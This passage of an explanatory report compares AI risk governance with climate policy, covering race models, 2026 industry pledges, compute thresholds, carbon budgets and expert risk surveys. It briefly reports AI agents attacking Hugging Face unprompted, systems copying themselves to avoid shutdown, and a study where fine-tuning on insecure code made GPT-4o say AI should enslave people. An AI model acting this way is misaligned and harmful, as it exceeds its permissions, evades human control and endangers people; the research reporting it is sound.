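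But this depends on developers believing the danger is large. A founder who puts his own company's risk at 1 percent may accept it in return for enormous wealth or for curing diseases, and would be happy for competitors to be cautious. The externality argument applies to him as it does to a coal plant, since almost all the harm would fall on other people. Agreement on the danger might not be enough either. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) list coordination failure among the things that make every AI risk worse, and point out that it can happen even when everyone agrees on the problem.

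### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how far a race would push developers to take fewer precautions. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ (mu), and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

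A team gets 1 if its own system works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's system works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own.

The simplest case is when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. Every team then chooses the same s and wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cost is that its system becomes more dangerous by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. At equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

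s = μ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that number is above 1. Adding teams or enmity lowers s. A high μ raises it, because when skill mostly decides the race, a team gains little by skimping on safety.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the two most capable teams matter. If the leader's capability advantage is Δ and its safety level is s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below s, so its payoff from winning would be just under s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, its payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between teams. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the safety level the leader chooses. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader's system is only 30 percent safe.

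The next table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas, for an example where μ is 2. A μ of 2 means that the largest possible gap in capability counts for twice as much as the difference between complete safety and none.

| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
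| Their own only | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In every row, adding teams raises the chance of disaster, and reducing enmity lowers it or leaves it unchanged. Surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals', because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and so does a team that knows a rival is close behind. Adding teams can reduce the danger, however, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win in a bigger field.

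The model leaves out a lot, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest adding fuzzy information, different levels of enmity between teams, and uncertainty about safety. Its race also happens once and has one winner, so only one system can cause a disaster, and extra teams add risk only by making the winner more reckless. In the earlier calculation with five developers, each developer's risk stayed fixed, and extra developers added more chances of disaster. Both effects could easily occur in the real world.

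Another assumption is that precautions only slow a team down. Amodei disagrees, describing a "race to the top" in which safer companies attract better staff and so push their competitors to copy them. He says many of the people Anthropic hired joined because of some particular responsible practice, and that other companies became more interested in a practice after a few candidates named it as their reason for turning them down. This is his account of his own company, and he accepts that competition also drives a race to the bottom.

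### The race in 2026

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities and linked to an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's reasons were that AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and that during the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without anyone asking them to. He proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on standards and limits to the speed of progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

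Anthropic committed immediately to the evaluators, which slowed it little. Amodei left the slowdown itself to agreements with others. He argued that a coordinated slowdown would let developers do safety work without losing commercial advantage or the American lead. A company in the race model would behave roughly this way, taking precautions alone when they barely slow it down and making more demanding ones conditional on its rivals. The fit is imperfect because Amodei also says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission.

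Amodei's competitors responded favourably. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to take in evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI also backed Amodei, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from release instead. Holding back releases would help against misuse, but much less against loss of control, which doesn't require a release. The potential financial rewards had not shrunk either. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* set these statements beside Anthropic's preparations for a stock-market listing and the $20 billion that xAI had raised.

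The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judged in December that the promise on evaluators had been only partly kept. The companies had let them in, but without an employee's full access, because they had trade secrets to protect. The race model gives another reason to be careful about access. An evaluator with full access would learn how capable a company's next system is as well as how safe it is, and rivals might race harder if they found out how capable it was. Evaluators would therefore need to report on safety without disclosing capability.

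On 29 September President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it commits them to "self-police" their AI development. Because the accord is voluntary, it does least to restrain the company that cares least about safety, which is a serious flaw if AI is a weakest-link problem. In November Amodei went further and outlined a five-part law, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still thought that a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. Mowshowitz wanted him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The answer matters a great deal in an assurance game, because reassurance about the other players cannot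 persuade one who would refuse even then.

Governments are much more hostile to one another. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump cancelled the signing of an earlier AI order in May because he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. According to Alberto, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold China back and keep American dominance.

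The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk. In September they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to accounts from both governments quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reported that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the talks should also cover good practice in testing advanced models. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, though VOA notes that no written statement from the meeting included this. At the APEC summit there, Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

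American policy combines these talks with chip restrictions, and Bessent said after the meeting that the restrictions would stay, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Amodei also wants both, supporting controls on chips and chipmaking equipment alongside a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. In the formula s = Δ/e, a bigger lead (Δ) lets the leader choose more safety (s), so holding China back could make American developers more careful. But if the restrictions also make each side more afraid of the other's success, e rises too, and if it doubles along with Δ, s doesn't change. The formula also assumes that the leader uses its lead for safety, which no law yet requires American companies to do.

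### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful environmental treaty dealt with an industry a little like the AI industry, the makers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, which shields life from ultraviolet light. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later joined it. Countries have since phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-destroying substances it covers.

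CFCs build up in the air like CO2, so limiting the damage also depended on everyone's combined cuts, but far fewer companies made them. The American firm DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. It came to support international limits after years of opposition, partly because it expected to sell the replacements, which would be profitable only if governments stopped its competitors from selling cheap CFCs. The Montreal Protocol also banned trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, and from 1990 a fund paid for poorer countries to switch. Barrett gives the trade ban much of the credit because, once enough countries had joined, it made staying out cost more than joining, which in effect turned a free-riding problem into an assurance game.

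AI, like CFCs, has few producers, and denying chips to countries that refuse to join an agreement could serve the same purpose as the trade ban on CFCs. But the safer AI designs that researchers have proposed are unproven, so no AI company has, as DuPont did, a safer product ready that a ban on the old one would help it sell.

Cheating on the Montreal Protocol was also easier to detect than cheating on an AI agreement would be. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and in 2019 they traced much of the increase to eastern China. They did this by measuring the air at distant monitoring stations, without entering a factory. A secret training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere, so an AI agreement would need inspectors. Companies resist inspectors even when they have volunteered for inspection, as in the argument over evaluators.

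### How the numbers affect the borrowed arguments

The externality argument for a price or limit is stronger for AI than for climate change, because it is far easier to impose one on ten companies and a few chip suppliers than on billions of people who burn fuel. AI developers would also suffer in a catastrophe themselves, which weakens the argument slightly, but this restrains only those who think a catastrophe is likely.

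The budget argument works only if harm depends on the combined total from all contributors. For AI, that is approximately true only if each developer's risk is small and independent of the others'. If the risks are large or share a cause, much of the danger remains when combined effort is capped but one developer continues.

The tail argument justifies spending only if the spending lowers the odds of the worst outcomes. A country that cuts its emissions always lowers those odds slightly. A country that stops its own AI developers may lower them a lot or hardly at all, depending on what other countries do. The argument therefore supports spending on agreements and inspection more strongly than it supports one country stopping alone. The precautionary and portfolio arguments don't depend on how many people cause the danger.

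## Does AI risk have anything like a carbon budget?

AI risk has no known equivalent of a carbon budget, which is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming passes a chosen limit. Scientists can calculate a carbon budget only because the climate responds to CO2 in an unusually simple way, and nobody has found a quantity in AI that affects risk so simply. An equivalent would be an attractive basis for a global limit on AI, because governments could divide it among countries and count it down year by year.

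### Calculating the budget

Warming is almost proportional to the total CO2 that people have emitted. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) uses a central estimate of 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. The relationship is almost proportional because two effects nearly cancel out. Each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before, but as total emissions grow, oceans and land absorb a smaller share of each tonne emitted, so more of it stays in the air.

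The budget follows from this ratio:

budget = (warming limit − warming so far − future warming from other pollutants − warming after CO2 emissions stop) ÷ warming per tonne − feedbacks that the other terms leave out

For an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, the numbers are as follows.

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Warming limit | 1.5 °C |
| Human-caused warming so far (average for 2016–2025) | 1.24 °C |
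| Future warming from other pollutants | 0.10 °C |
| Warming after CO2 emissions stop | 0 °C |
| Warming left for CO2 | 0.16 °C |
| Divided by 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes | about 356 billion tonnes |
| Less emissions since the middle of that decade | 213 billion tonnes |
| Less feedbacks such as thawing permafrost | 7 billion tonnes |
| Left from the start of 2026 | about 136 billion tonnes |

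Forster and colleagues put the remaining budget at 130 billion tonnes, a little more than three years of emissions at the 2025 rate of 42 billion. The gap between 136 and 130 is probably due to rounding, since a hundredth of a degree corresponds to 22 billion tonnes. The budget also depends on the desired chance of staying below 1.5 °C. For an 83 percent chance, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives only 30 billion tonnes, less than the world emits in a year.

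The figure for other pollutants assumes that by 2050 the world cuts methane by about half, nitrous oxide by a fifth and sulphur dioxide by 80 percent. Cutting sulphur dioxide adds warming, because the gas forms particles that reflect sunlight. Depending on how much these emissions fall, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is more than the entire remaining budget for 1.5 °C.

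Warming after emissions stop is zero in the table because the oceans keep absorbing CO2, which roughly offsets the warming still to come. The true value could be somewhat higher or lower. The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) is reassessing both this value and the warming per tonne before the next IPCC report.

### Why the published budgets differ

The Global Carbon Project's *Key Targets 2025* (2025) gives 170 billion tonnes for the same limit and starting date, the average of two estimates. The first, 250 billion, is the IPCC's 2021 budget minus the world's emissions since then. The second, 90 billion, is the budget from the previous year's edition of the *Indicators*, brought forward to January 2026. It is lower mainly because it used newer models, which project more warming as the particles that cool the planet disappear.

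These estimates don't always fall by the amount the world emits. In November 2026 the Global Carbon Project put the budget at 150 billion tonnes, a figure that Portfolio's *Megtorpanó kibocsátás, gyorsuló melegedés* (2026) dates from the start of 2027. The world was on course to emit about 43 billion tonnes in 2026, which would have cut the old figure to about 127 billion. The estimate in the *Indicators* stayed at 130 billion for two years, even though the world emitted 42 billion in between. According to Climate Change Tracker, human-caused warming had risen less than expected in the latest reassessment, which offset most of the year's emissions.

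A difference of 40 billion tonnes is large when so little of the budget is left, but it is only about 1.5 percent of what people have emitted since 1850. Scientists agree on the method and differ slightly over the inputs. These differences also matter less for a looser limit. For 2 °C, the Portfolio article gives a remaining budget of 1,035 billion tonnes, about 24 years of emissions.

### What makes a budget possible

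The calculation depends on four facts. People can measure CO2 as a single quantity, warming rises almost in proportion to that quantity, the timing of emissions matters little, and the source makes no difference, so a tonne from a Polish power station has the same effect as a tonne from a burning forest in Indonesia.

None of these approximations is exact. Forster and colleagues put the uncertainty at about 8 percent for fossil emissions and about 70 percent for land-use emissions. Timing starts to matter if the world goes far over the budget and then tries to remove the excess, because the cooling from removing a large amount of CO2 may not match the warming it caused. The approximations are still good enough to give an exchange rate between the fuel people burn, which they can control, and the limit they want to keep. A budget for AI would need a similar exchange rate.

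### Adding up all training

The nearest counterpart to cumulative emissions is the total compute, or computing power, ever used to train AI. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic step on a chip. Compute is fairly easy to measure if the developer cooperates. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second at full speed would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days.

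But the world's total training compute is a poor measure of the danger. A thousand training runs of 10^23 FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10^26 FLOP, but they produce a thousand weak models instead of one strong one. The danger also doesn't build up the way CO2 does. A model stops adding to it once the developer deletes every copy, whereas the CO2 from a power station stays in the air after the station is demolished.

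Total compute does matter indirectly, because developers also use compute for experiments that lead to better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued 36 improvements in training methods, estimated the compute used to develop each, and found that only very tight caps on compute would dramatically slow this kind of progress. The world's stock of chips also limits how many copies of a system can run at once, and more copies can do more damage. But running a chip doesn't use it up the way emissions use up a carbon budget.

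### Limiting the compute for each model

Most proposals therefore apply to single models. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and the model's developer must notify the European Commission, test it and reduce serious risks. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, published in 2025 would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also bases a global pause on compute thresholds. It calls them an indirect but practical proxy for risk, because regulators can act on compute before a dangerous capability appears.

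A limit of this kind works like the speed limit described earlier, so governments have nothing to share out.

Compute is also only loosely related to danger. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered and unfiltered models on the same amount of text, using about the same compute, but only the unfiltered models gained knowledge of hazardous biology. The drug-design program that generated structures for nerve agents used far too little compute to reach any of these thresholds.

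### How better algorithms erode a cap

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, after t years a cap of K FLOP lets a developer train a model that would have taken K × gᵗ FLOP at the start. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^26 FLOP and efficiency triples every year. After two years, a developer who obeys the cap can train a model that would have taken 9 × 10^26 FLOP when the treaty was signed. If efficiency rises sixfold each year, the figure is 3.6 × 10^27.

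Estimates of g vary widely. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. Their plausible range was five to fourteen months. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues combined many tests into a single scale and found somewhat faster progress, though broadly in line with earlier work. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year across several studies.

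The next table shows what this range means for a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The last column roughly estimates when a powerful home graphics card could do a training run that takes 10^26 FLOP today, if it ran non-stop for a year. Such a card performs about 10^14 operations a second, or 3 × 10^21 in a year.

| Yearly efficiency gain | What the cap allows after two years, in today's FLOP | Cap needed after two years to allow no more than today | Years until one home graphics card is enough |
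|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 | about 9 |
| 6 times | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | about 6 |
| 60 times | 3.6 × 10^29 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 2 to 3 |

The last column assumes that gains continue at the same rate, which is not guaranteed, and does not account for the card's limited memory. *The Closing Window* warns that controlling AI through compute would probably become infeasible once a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

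Regulators can lower a cap on training compute as algorithms improve, but they then have to regulate more developers. Only a handful of companies can afford a training run of 10^26 FLOP, while many universities and small firms can afford one of 10^22. A carbon budget doesn't have this problem, because a tonne of CO2 will cause about as much warming in ten years as it does today.

Developers can also improve a model's results without a large training run by letting it work longer on each question, or by having it make many attempts and keeping the best. This uses compute when people run the model instead of during training. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that a rule aimed at heavy use would also become less effective over time, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to run a capable model as well as to train one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies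 two more gaps. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, which takes much less compute than training the large one, or fine-tune an existing model (train it further on a narrower set of material), which typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute.

### Thresholds as a trigger for scrutiny

These weaknesses matter much less if crossing a threshold only leads to an inspection, as Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024. They considered training compute the best available first filter because it correlates with capability, regulators can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it. They accepted that it is an imperfect measure of risk, and argued that tests of the model, rather than compute alone, should determine what precautions a developer must take. The filter can flag harmless models quite often, since their developers only face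 some extra paperwork and testing. Missing a dangerous model is more serious because nobody would inspect it.

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued the opposite in the same year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that she thought the link between compute and risk was too uncertain and changeable, and that she called fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She preferred thresholds that adjust to the models being released, combined with other measures of risk. Cohere would have had to comply with such rules, but the evidence on efficiency since then has mostly supported her objection to fixed numbers. That evidence weakens Heim and Koessler's case less, because they also wanted regulators to update the thresholds.

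Since 2024 the rules have mostly followed Heim and Koessler, and none forbids training a model above its compute threshold. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Later that year California adopted the same threshold in a law that requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and requires a state agency to review the law's definitions every year. The EU's duties for developers of the largest models began to apply in August 2025. Developers can argue that a model above 10^25 FLOP isn't dangerous, and the Commission can apply the duties to smaller models. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* notes that the Commission can also change the threshold without a full vote of the European Parliament.

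### Limiting capability directly

A government could instead forbid systems that can do certain things, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen or copy themselves to other computers and avoid being shut down. Better algorithms would not weaken this limit, because it applies to dangerous abilities however they are produced.

A capability limit resembles the 1.5 °C target more than the carbon budget. Governments agreed on a temperature, and scientists converted it into tonnes of CO₂ using a ratio of 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes. No stable ratio converts a forbidden capability into FLOP, because the ratio changes by a factor of three or more each year and depends on what goes into the training. Developers therefore find out whether a system exceeds the limit mainly by testing it after training. These tests are imprecise. Anthropic, for example, was somewhat uncertain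 in its verdict on its model's biology skills. Capabilities also don't add up across developers, so a capability limit gives governments no total to divide.

### Adding up the chance of catastrophe

The chance of catastrophe itself comes closest to a true budget. If the systems that people build have survival chances s₁, s₂ and so on, each worked out on the assumption that all the earlier ones turned out safe, the total chance of catastrophe is

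1 − (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)

The earlier calculation for five developers also works for systems released over time. If governments decided that the total risk of disaster must stay below 10 percent, and each new system carried a 2 percent chance of disaster, the budget would allow five systems. Five would bring the total to 9.6 percent, and a sixth would bring it to 11.4 percent. The logarithms of the survival chances add up exactly, much as tonnes of carbon do.

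In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, at about one in six over the next hundred years, with AI as the largest source of risk. If every century were that dangerous, humanity would have a 48 percent chance of surviving four centuries and a 16 percent chance of surviving ten. Ord concludes that this level of risk is unsustainable and that people must bring it down and keep it down. If the risk instead started at one in six and halved every century, the total over all future centuries would stay just below 30 percent.

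This has serious problems as a budget for AI, though. Nobody can measure the chance that a particular system will cause a catastrophe, and developers seeking permission to build a system would have a strong incentive to give a low estimate. The shares are also not interchangeable if the systems could fail for the same reason, such as a flaw in the standard training method. The first developer to build a powerful enough system then takes on all of that shared risk, and if the system turns out to be safe, later developers add none of it.

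Risk also differs from CO2 in that past emissions still warm the planet, while a gamble that humanity has survived does no further harm. If each AI system has a 2 percent chance of causing disaster, then after five safe systems the sixth is no riskier than the fifth was, and anyone who accepted the fifth has no new reason to refuse the sixth. Humanity could accept fifty systems this way, one at a time, even though the total risk, judged from the start, is 64 percent. A limit on total risk would prevent this only if people committed to it in advance and didn't set a new one when they reached it.

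### Effects on the borrowed arguments

The case for a budget is much weaker for AI than for climate change, because a budget needs a measurable quantity that tracks the danger. Training compute can be measured but doesn't track the danger, and nobody can measure the chance of catastrophe. There is still a case for limiting each system, though governments would have to keep revising the limits.

A tax on compute, which the externality argument might suggest, would weaken over time, as a cap would. If efficiency tripled every year, the tax per FLOP would have to triple every year to keep the same charge on the same capability. The precautionary argument becomes somewhat stronger, because governments can't track how much of an AI budget remains and plan to stop when little is left. The tail and portfolio arguments don't depend on a total budget, so they are unaffected.

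The lack of a total budget for AI also changes what a treaty could offer. A poor country can accept a carbon limit in return for a larger share of the remaining tonnes. A cap on each AI model would give that country no share to claim, and if the cap applied only to new models, it would also preserve the lead of whoever trained the biggest ones first. Negotiators would have to offer something else, such as access to the systems the leaders have already built.

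## How good is the science behind the worst-case estimates?

A carbon budget uses a central estimate of how strongly the climate responds to CO2. Scientists have studied the uncertainty in that estimate for decades, and they can explain why the true response could be further above it than below it. They know much less about how much harm a given amount of warming would do. For AI, researchers have no reliable estimate of either the chance of a dangerous system or the damage it would cause, and they disagree about whether this ignorance is a reason to worry more or less.

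### Where the climate tail comes from

If CO2 doubled and nothing else in the climate changed, the planet would eventually warm by about 1.2 °C. But other things do change. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is itself a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea, which absorb more sunlight. Clouds change too, in ways that are harder to predict. Climate scientists call these effects feedbacks and combine them into a number f, which is how much further warming each degree of warming causes. With f at 0.6, the first 1.2 °C causes another 0.72 °C, which causes another 0.43 °C, and so on. The steps keep shrinking, and they add up to

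warming = 1.2 / (1 − f)

which in this case is 3 °C.

*Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Roe and Baker, 2007) used this relationship to explain the long tail. Suppose the best estimate of f is 0.6, and the true value could just as easily be 0.15 higher or lower. If f is 0.45, the warming is 2.2 °C, which is 0.8 °C less than the best estimate. If f is 0.75, the warming is 4.8 °C, which is 1.8 °C more. According to RealClimate (2007), a blog run by climate scientists, the result is lopsided because the formula divides by 1 − f, which gets small quickly as f rises.

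If f follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a spread of 0.15, there is a 19 percent chance that warming exceeds 4.5 °C but only a 0.4 percent chance that it stays below 1.5 °C. Both thresholds are 1.5 °C from the best estimate. As f approaches 1, the warming in the formula grows without limit, and the probability of extreme values shrinks only as a power of the warming, which is the kind of fat tail that worried Weitzman.

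Roe and Baker concluded that learning more about individual feedbacks would do little to reduce the odds of very high warming. Hannart et al. (2009) disagreed, finding with the same simple framework that reducing the spread in feedbacks reduces the uncertainty about warming almost proportionally. The example above supports them, since halving the spread of f cuts the chance of more than 4.5 °C from 19 percent to 4 percent. Roe and Armour (2011) then found that the observations would have to change by an implausible amount to make the distribution symmetric. So research can reduce the odds of very high warming, but any remaining error is still likely to be larger on the hot side.

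### Combining independent evidence

In 2020 Steven Sherwood and colleagues estimated climate sensitivity from three kinds of evidence: the physics of individual feedbacks, the warming measured since the nineteenth century, and much older climates such as the last ice age. Each makes up for weaknesses in the others. The measured warming does little to rule out high sensitivities, because the oceans have not finished warming and particles from air pollution have offset some of the warming, so the IPCC took only a lower limit from it. The ice age is better evidence against high sensitivities, because a very sensitive planet would have cooled much more than the Earth did.

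Independent evidence is powerful because its effects on the odds multiply. Suppose that each of three independent kinds of evidence is half as likely to look the way it does if the sensitivity is 5 °C as it is if the sensitivity is 3 °C. Together they reduce the odds of 5 °C relative to 3 °C to one-eighth of what they were. *Assembling the climate story* describes the method as reasoning by refutation. Scientists work out what would have to be true for an extreme value to be right, and then check whether those things are true.

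Sherwood's team, writing for Skeptical Science, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would likely cause 2.6 to 4.1 °C of long-term warming, with less than a 5 percent chance of less than 2 °C and a 6 to 18 percent chance of more than 4.5 °C. In 2021 the IPCC gave a best estimate of 3 °C, a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C (at least a 66 percent chance) and a very likely range of 2 to 5 °C (at least 90 percent). It had high confidence in the bottom of the wider range but only medium confidence in the top. Its 2013 report had given a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C, the same range an American panel estimated in 1979.

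The range narrowed even though climate models did not converge. *Network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* notes that the latest generation of models gave a wider spread than the one before, with a higher top end. High values have not been ruled out either. Weitzman's example assumed a 15 percent chance of 4.5 °C or more, and 4.5 °C is still within the range that Sherwood's team gave.

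Scientists still disagree about climate sensitivity. In 2025 James Hansen, who led NASA's climate institute for three decades, and his colleagues put it at 4.5 °C, because they think pollution has hidden more warming than the IPCC assumes. The same year, Gunnar Myhre and colleagues found that models with a low sensitivity, especially those below 2.5 °C, failed to reproduce the satellite-measured trend in the extra heat the Earth is absorbing. This is evidence against low values, but not for Hansen's. Zhou, Dou and colleagues (2026) studied ice in clouds and reached a less alarming conclusion in *Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity*. Hansen's figure is above the IPCC's likely range but inside its very likely one, so the dispute is about a degree or two, and more years of measurements should help to settle it.

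### From warming to damage

To estimate how much harm a given amount of warming would do, economists use a damage function, a formula that converts degrees of warming into a percentage of lost economic output. The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that the damage functions in most climate models were "completely made up", because neither theory nor data supported them at high temperatures.

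Two functions illustrate the problem, one that Nordhaus used in the 2016 version of his climate model and one that Weitzman proposed in 2012.

| Warming | Output lost (Nordhaus) | Output lost (Weitzman) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 4 °C | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| 6 °C | 8.5% | 50% |

Nordhaus's and Weitzman's estimates of economic damage are almost the same at 2 °C of warming, so evidence from the warming so far can't show which is right. At 6 °C, Nordhaus's estimate is a loss about the size of a bad recession, while Weitzman's is the loss of half the world's output. Weitzman chose his 6 °C figure as a plausible guess, and Nordhaus extended a curve fitted to studies of much milder warming.

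Newer statistical studies use data on how past weather affected local economies, but their results can be sensitive to small changes in the data. A 2024 study in *Nature* predicted a 62 percent loss of world output by 2100 if emissions stay high. Critics found that leaving out Uzbekistan, which had faulty data, cut the predicted loss to 23 percent, and the authors retracted the study in December 2025.

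Pindyck did not conclude that governments should wait. He suggested that economists drop the elaborate models and ask experts for the probability of extreme losses, and he later ran such a survey. The worst-case estimates for climate change therefore combine good physics with something close to a survey of opinion, while the estimates for AI rest mostly on such surveys.

### Asking researchers about AI

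AI Impacts, an American research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the latest round, which the group carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The group asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean was 18.3 percent. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 26 percent of respondents put the probability at 25 percent or higher.

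The researchers disagreed widely. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90 percent of answers in the 2023 round ran from 0 to 70 percent. The equivalent range for climate sensitivity is 2 to 5 °C, so the top is two and a half times the bottom.

The question also gives no date, and it combines extinction with a permanent loss of power that many people would survive. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised an earlier round for framing the question in a way that encourages people to think of AI as an existential threat. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that people underestimate the quality of the survey's methods, partly because the group had described them too briefly. The sample is a bigger worry. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published in six leading venues, and about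 10 percent replied. The group thinks researchers at frontier developers, who publish less in these venues than they used to, are probably underrepresented.

Another result suggests that many respondents hadn't thought their answers through. The 2024 respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. But when AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, they gave even odds only by 2098. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, and although the two definitions differ, AI Impacts can't fully explain the 56-year gap.

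Polls of other groups have defined disaster differently, so even similar percentages are hard to compare. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert it surveyed put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 percent if AI advances rapidly by 2030. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts and set a much lower bar, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of reaching that bar within five years.

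Individual estimates are even further apart. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50 percent, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI puts it at 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Swedish newspaper's poll of 50 Nordic experts. Three mathematics professors at one university in Gothenburg gave 60 to 80 percent, others thought the risk was low, and some said nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

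Agreement between experts wouldn't be strong evidence either, because they read one another's work. Kauk's own study is an extreme example. He put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, and their median answer was 10 percent, with 90 percent of the answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. He thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including published polls, and 18 percent of their explanations mentioned surveys or experts. Sherwood's three kinds of evidence, by contrast, could have contradicted one another.

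### Demonstrations, incidents and growth models

Experiments show that training can give AI systems harmful tendencies that nobody intended. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. When they asked it selected questions that had nothing to do with programming, it gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave people. The effect did not appear when they trained the model on the same code but had the users in the examples ask for insecure code for a class.

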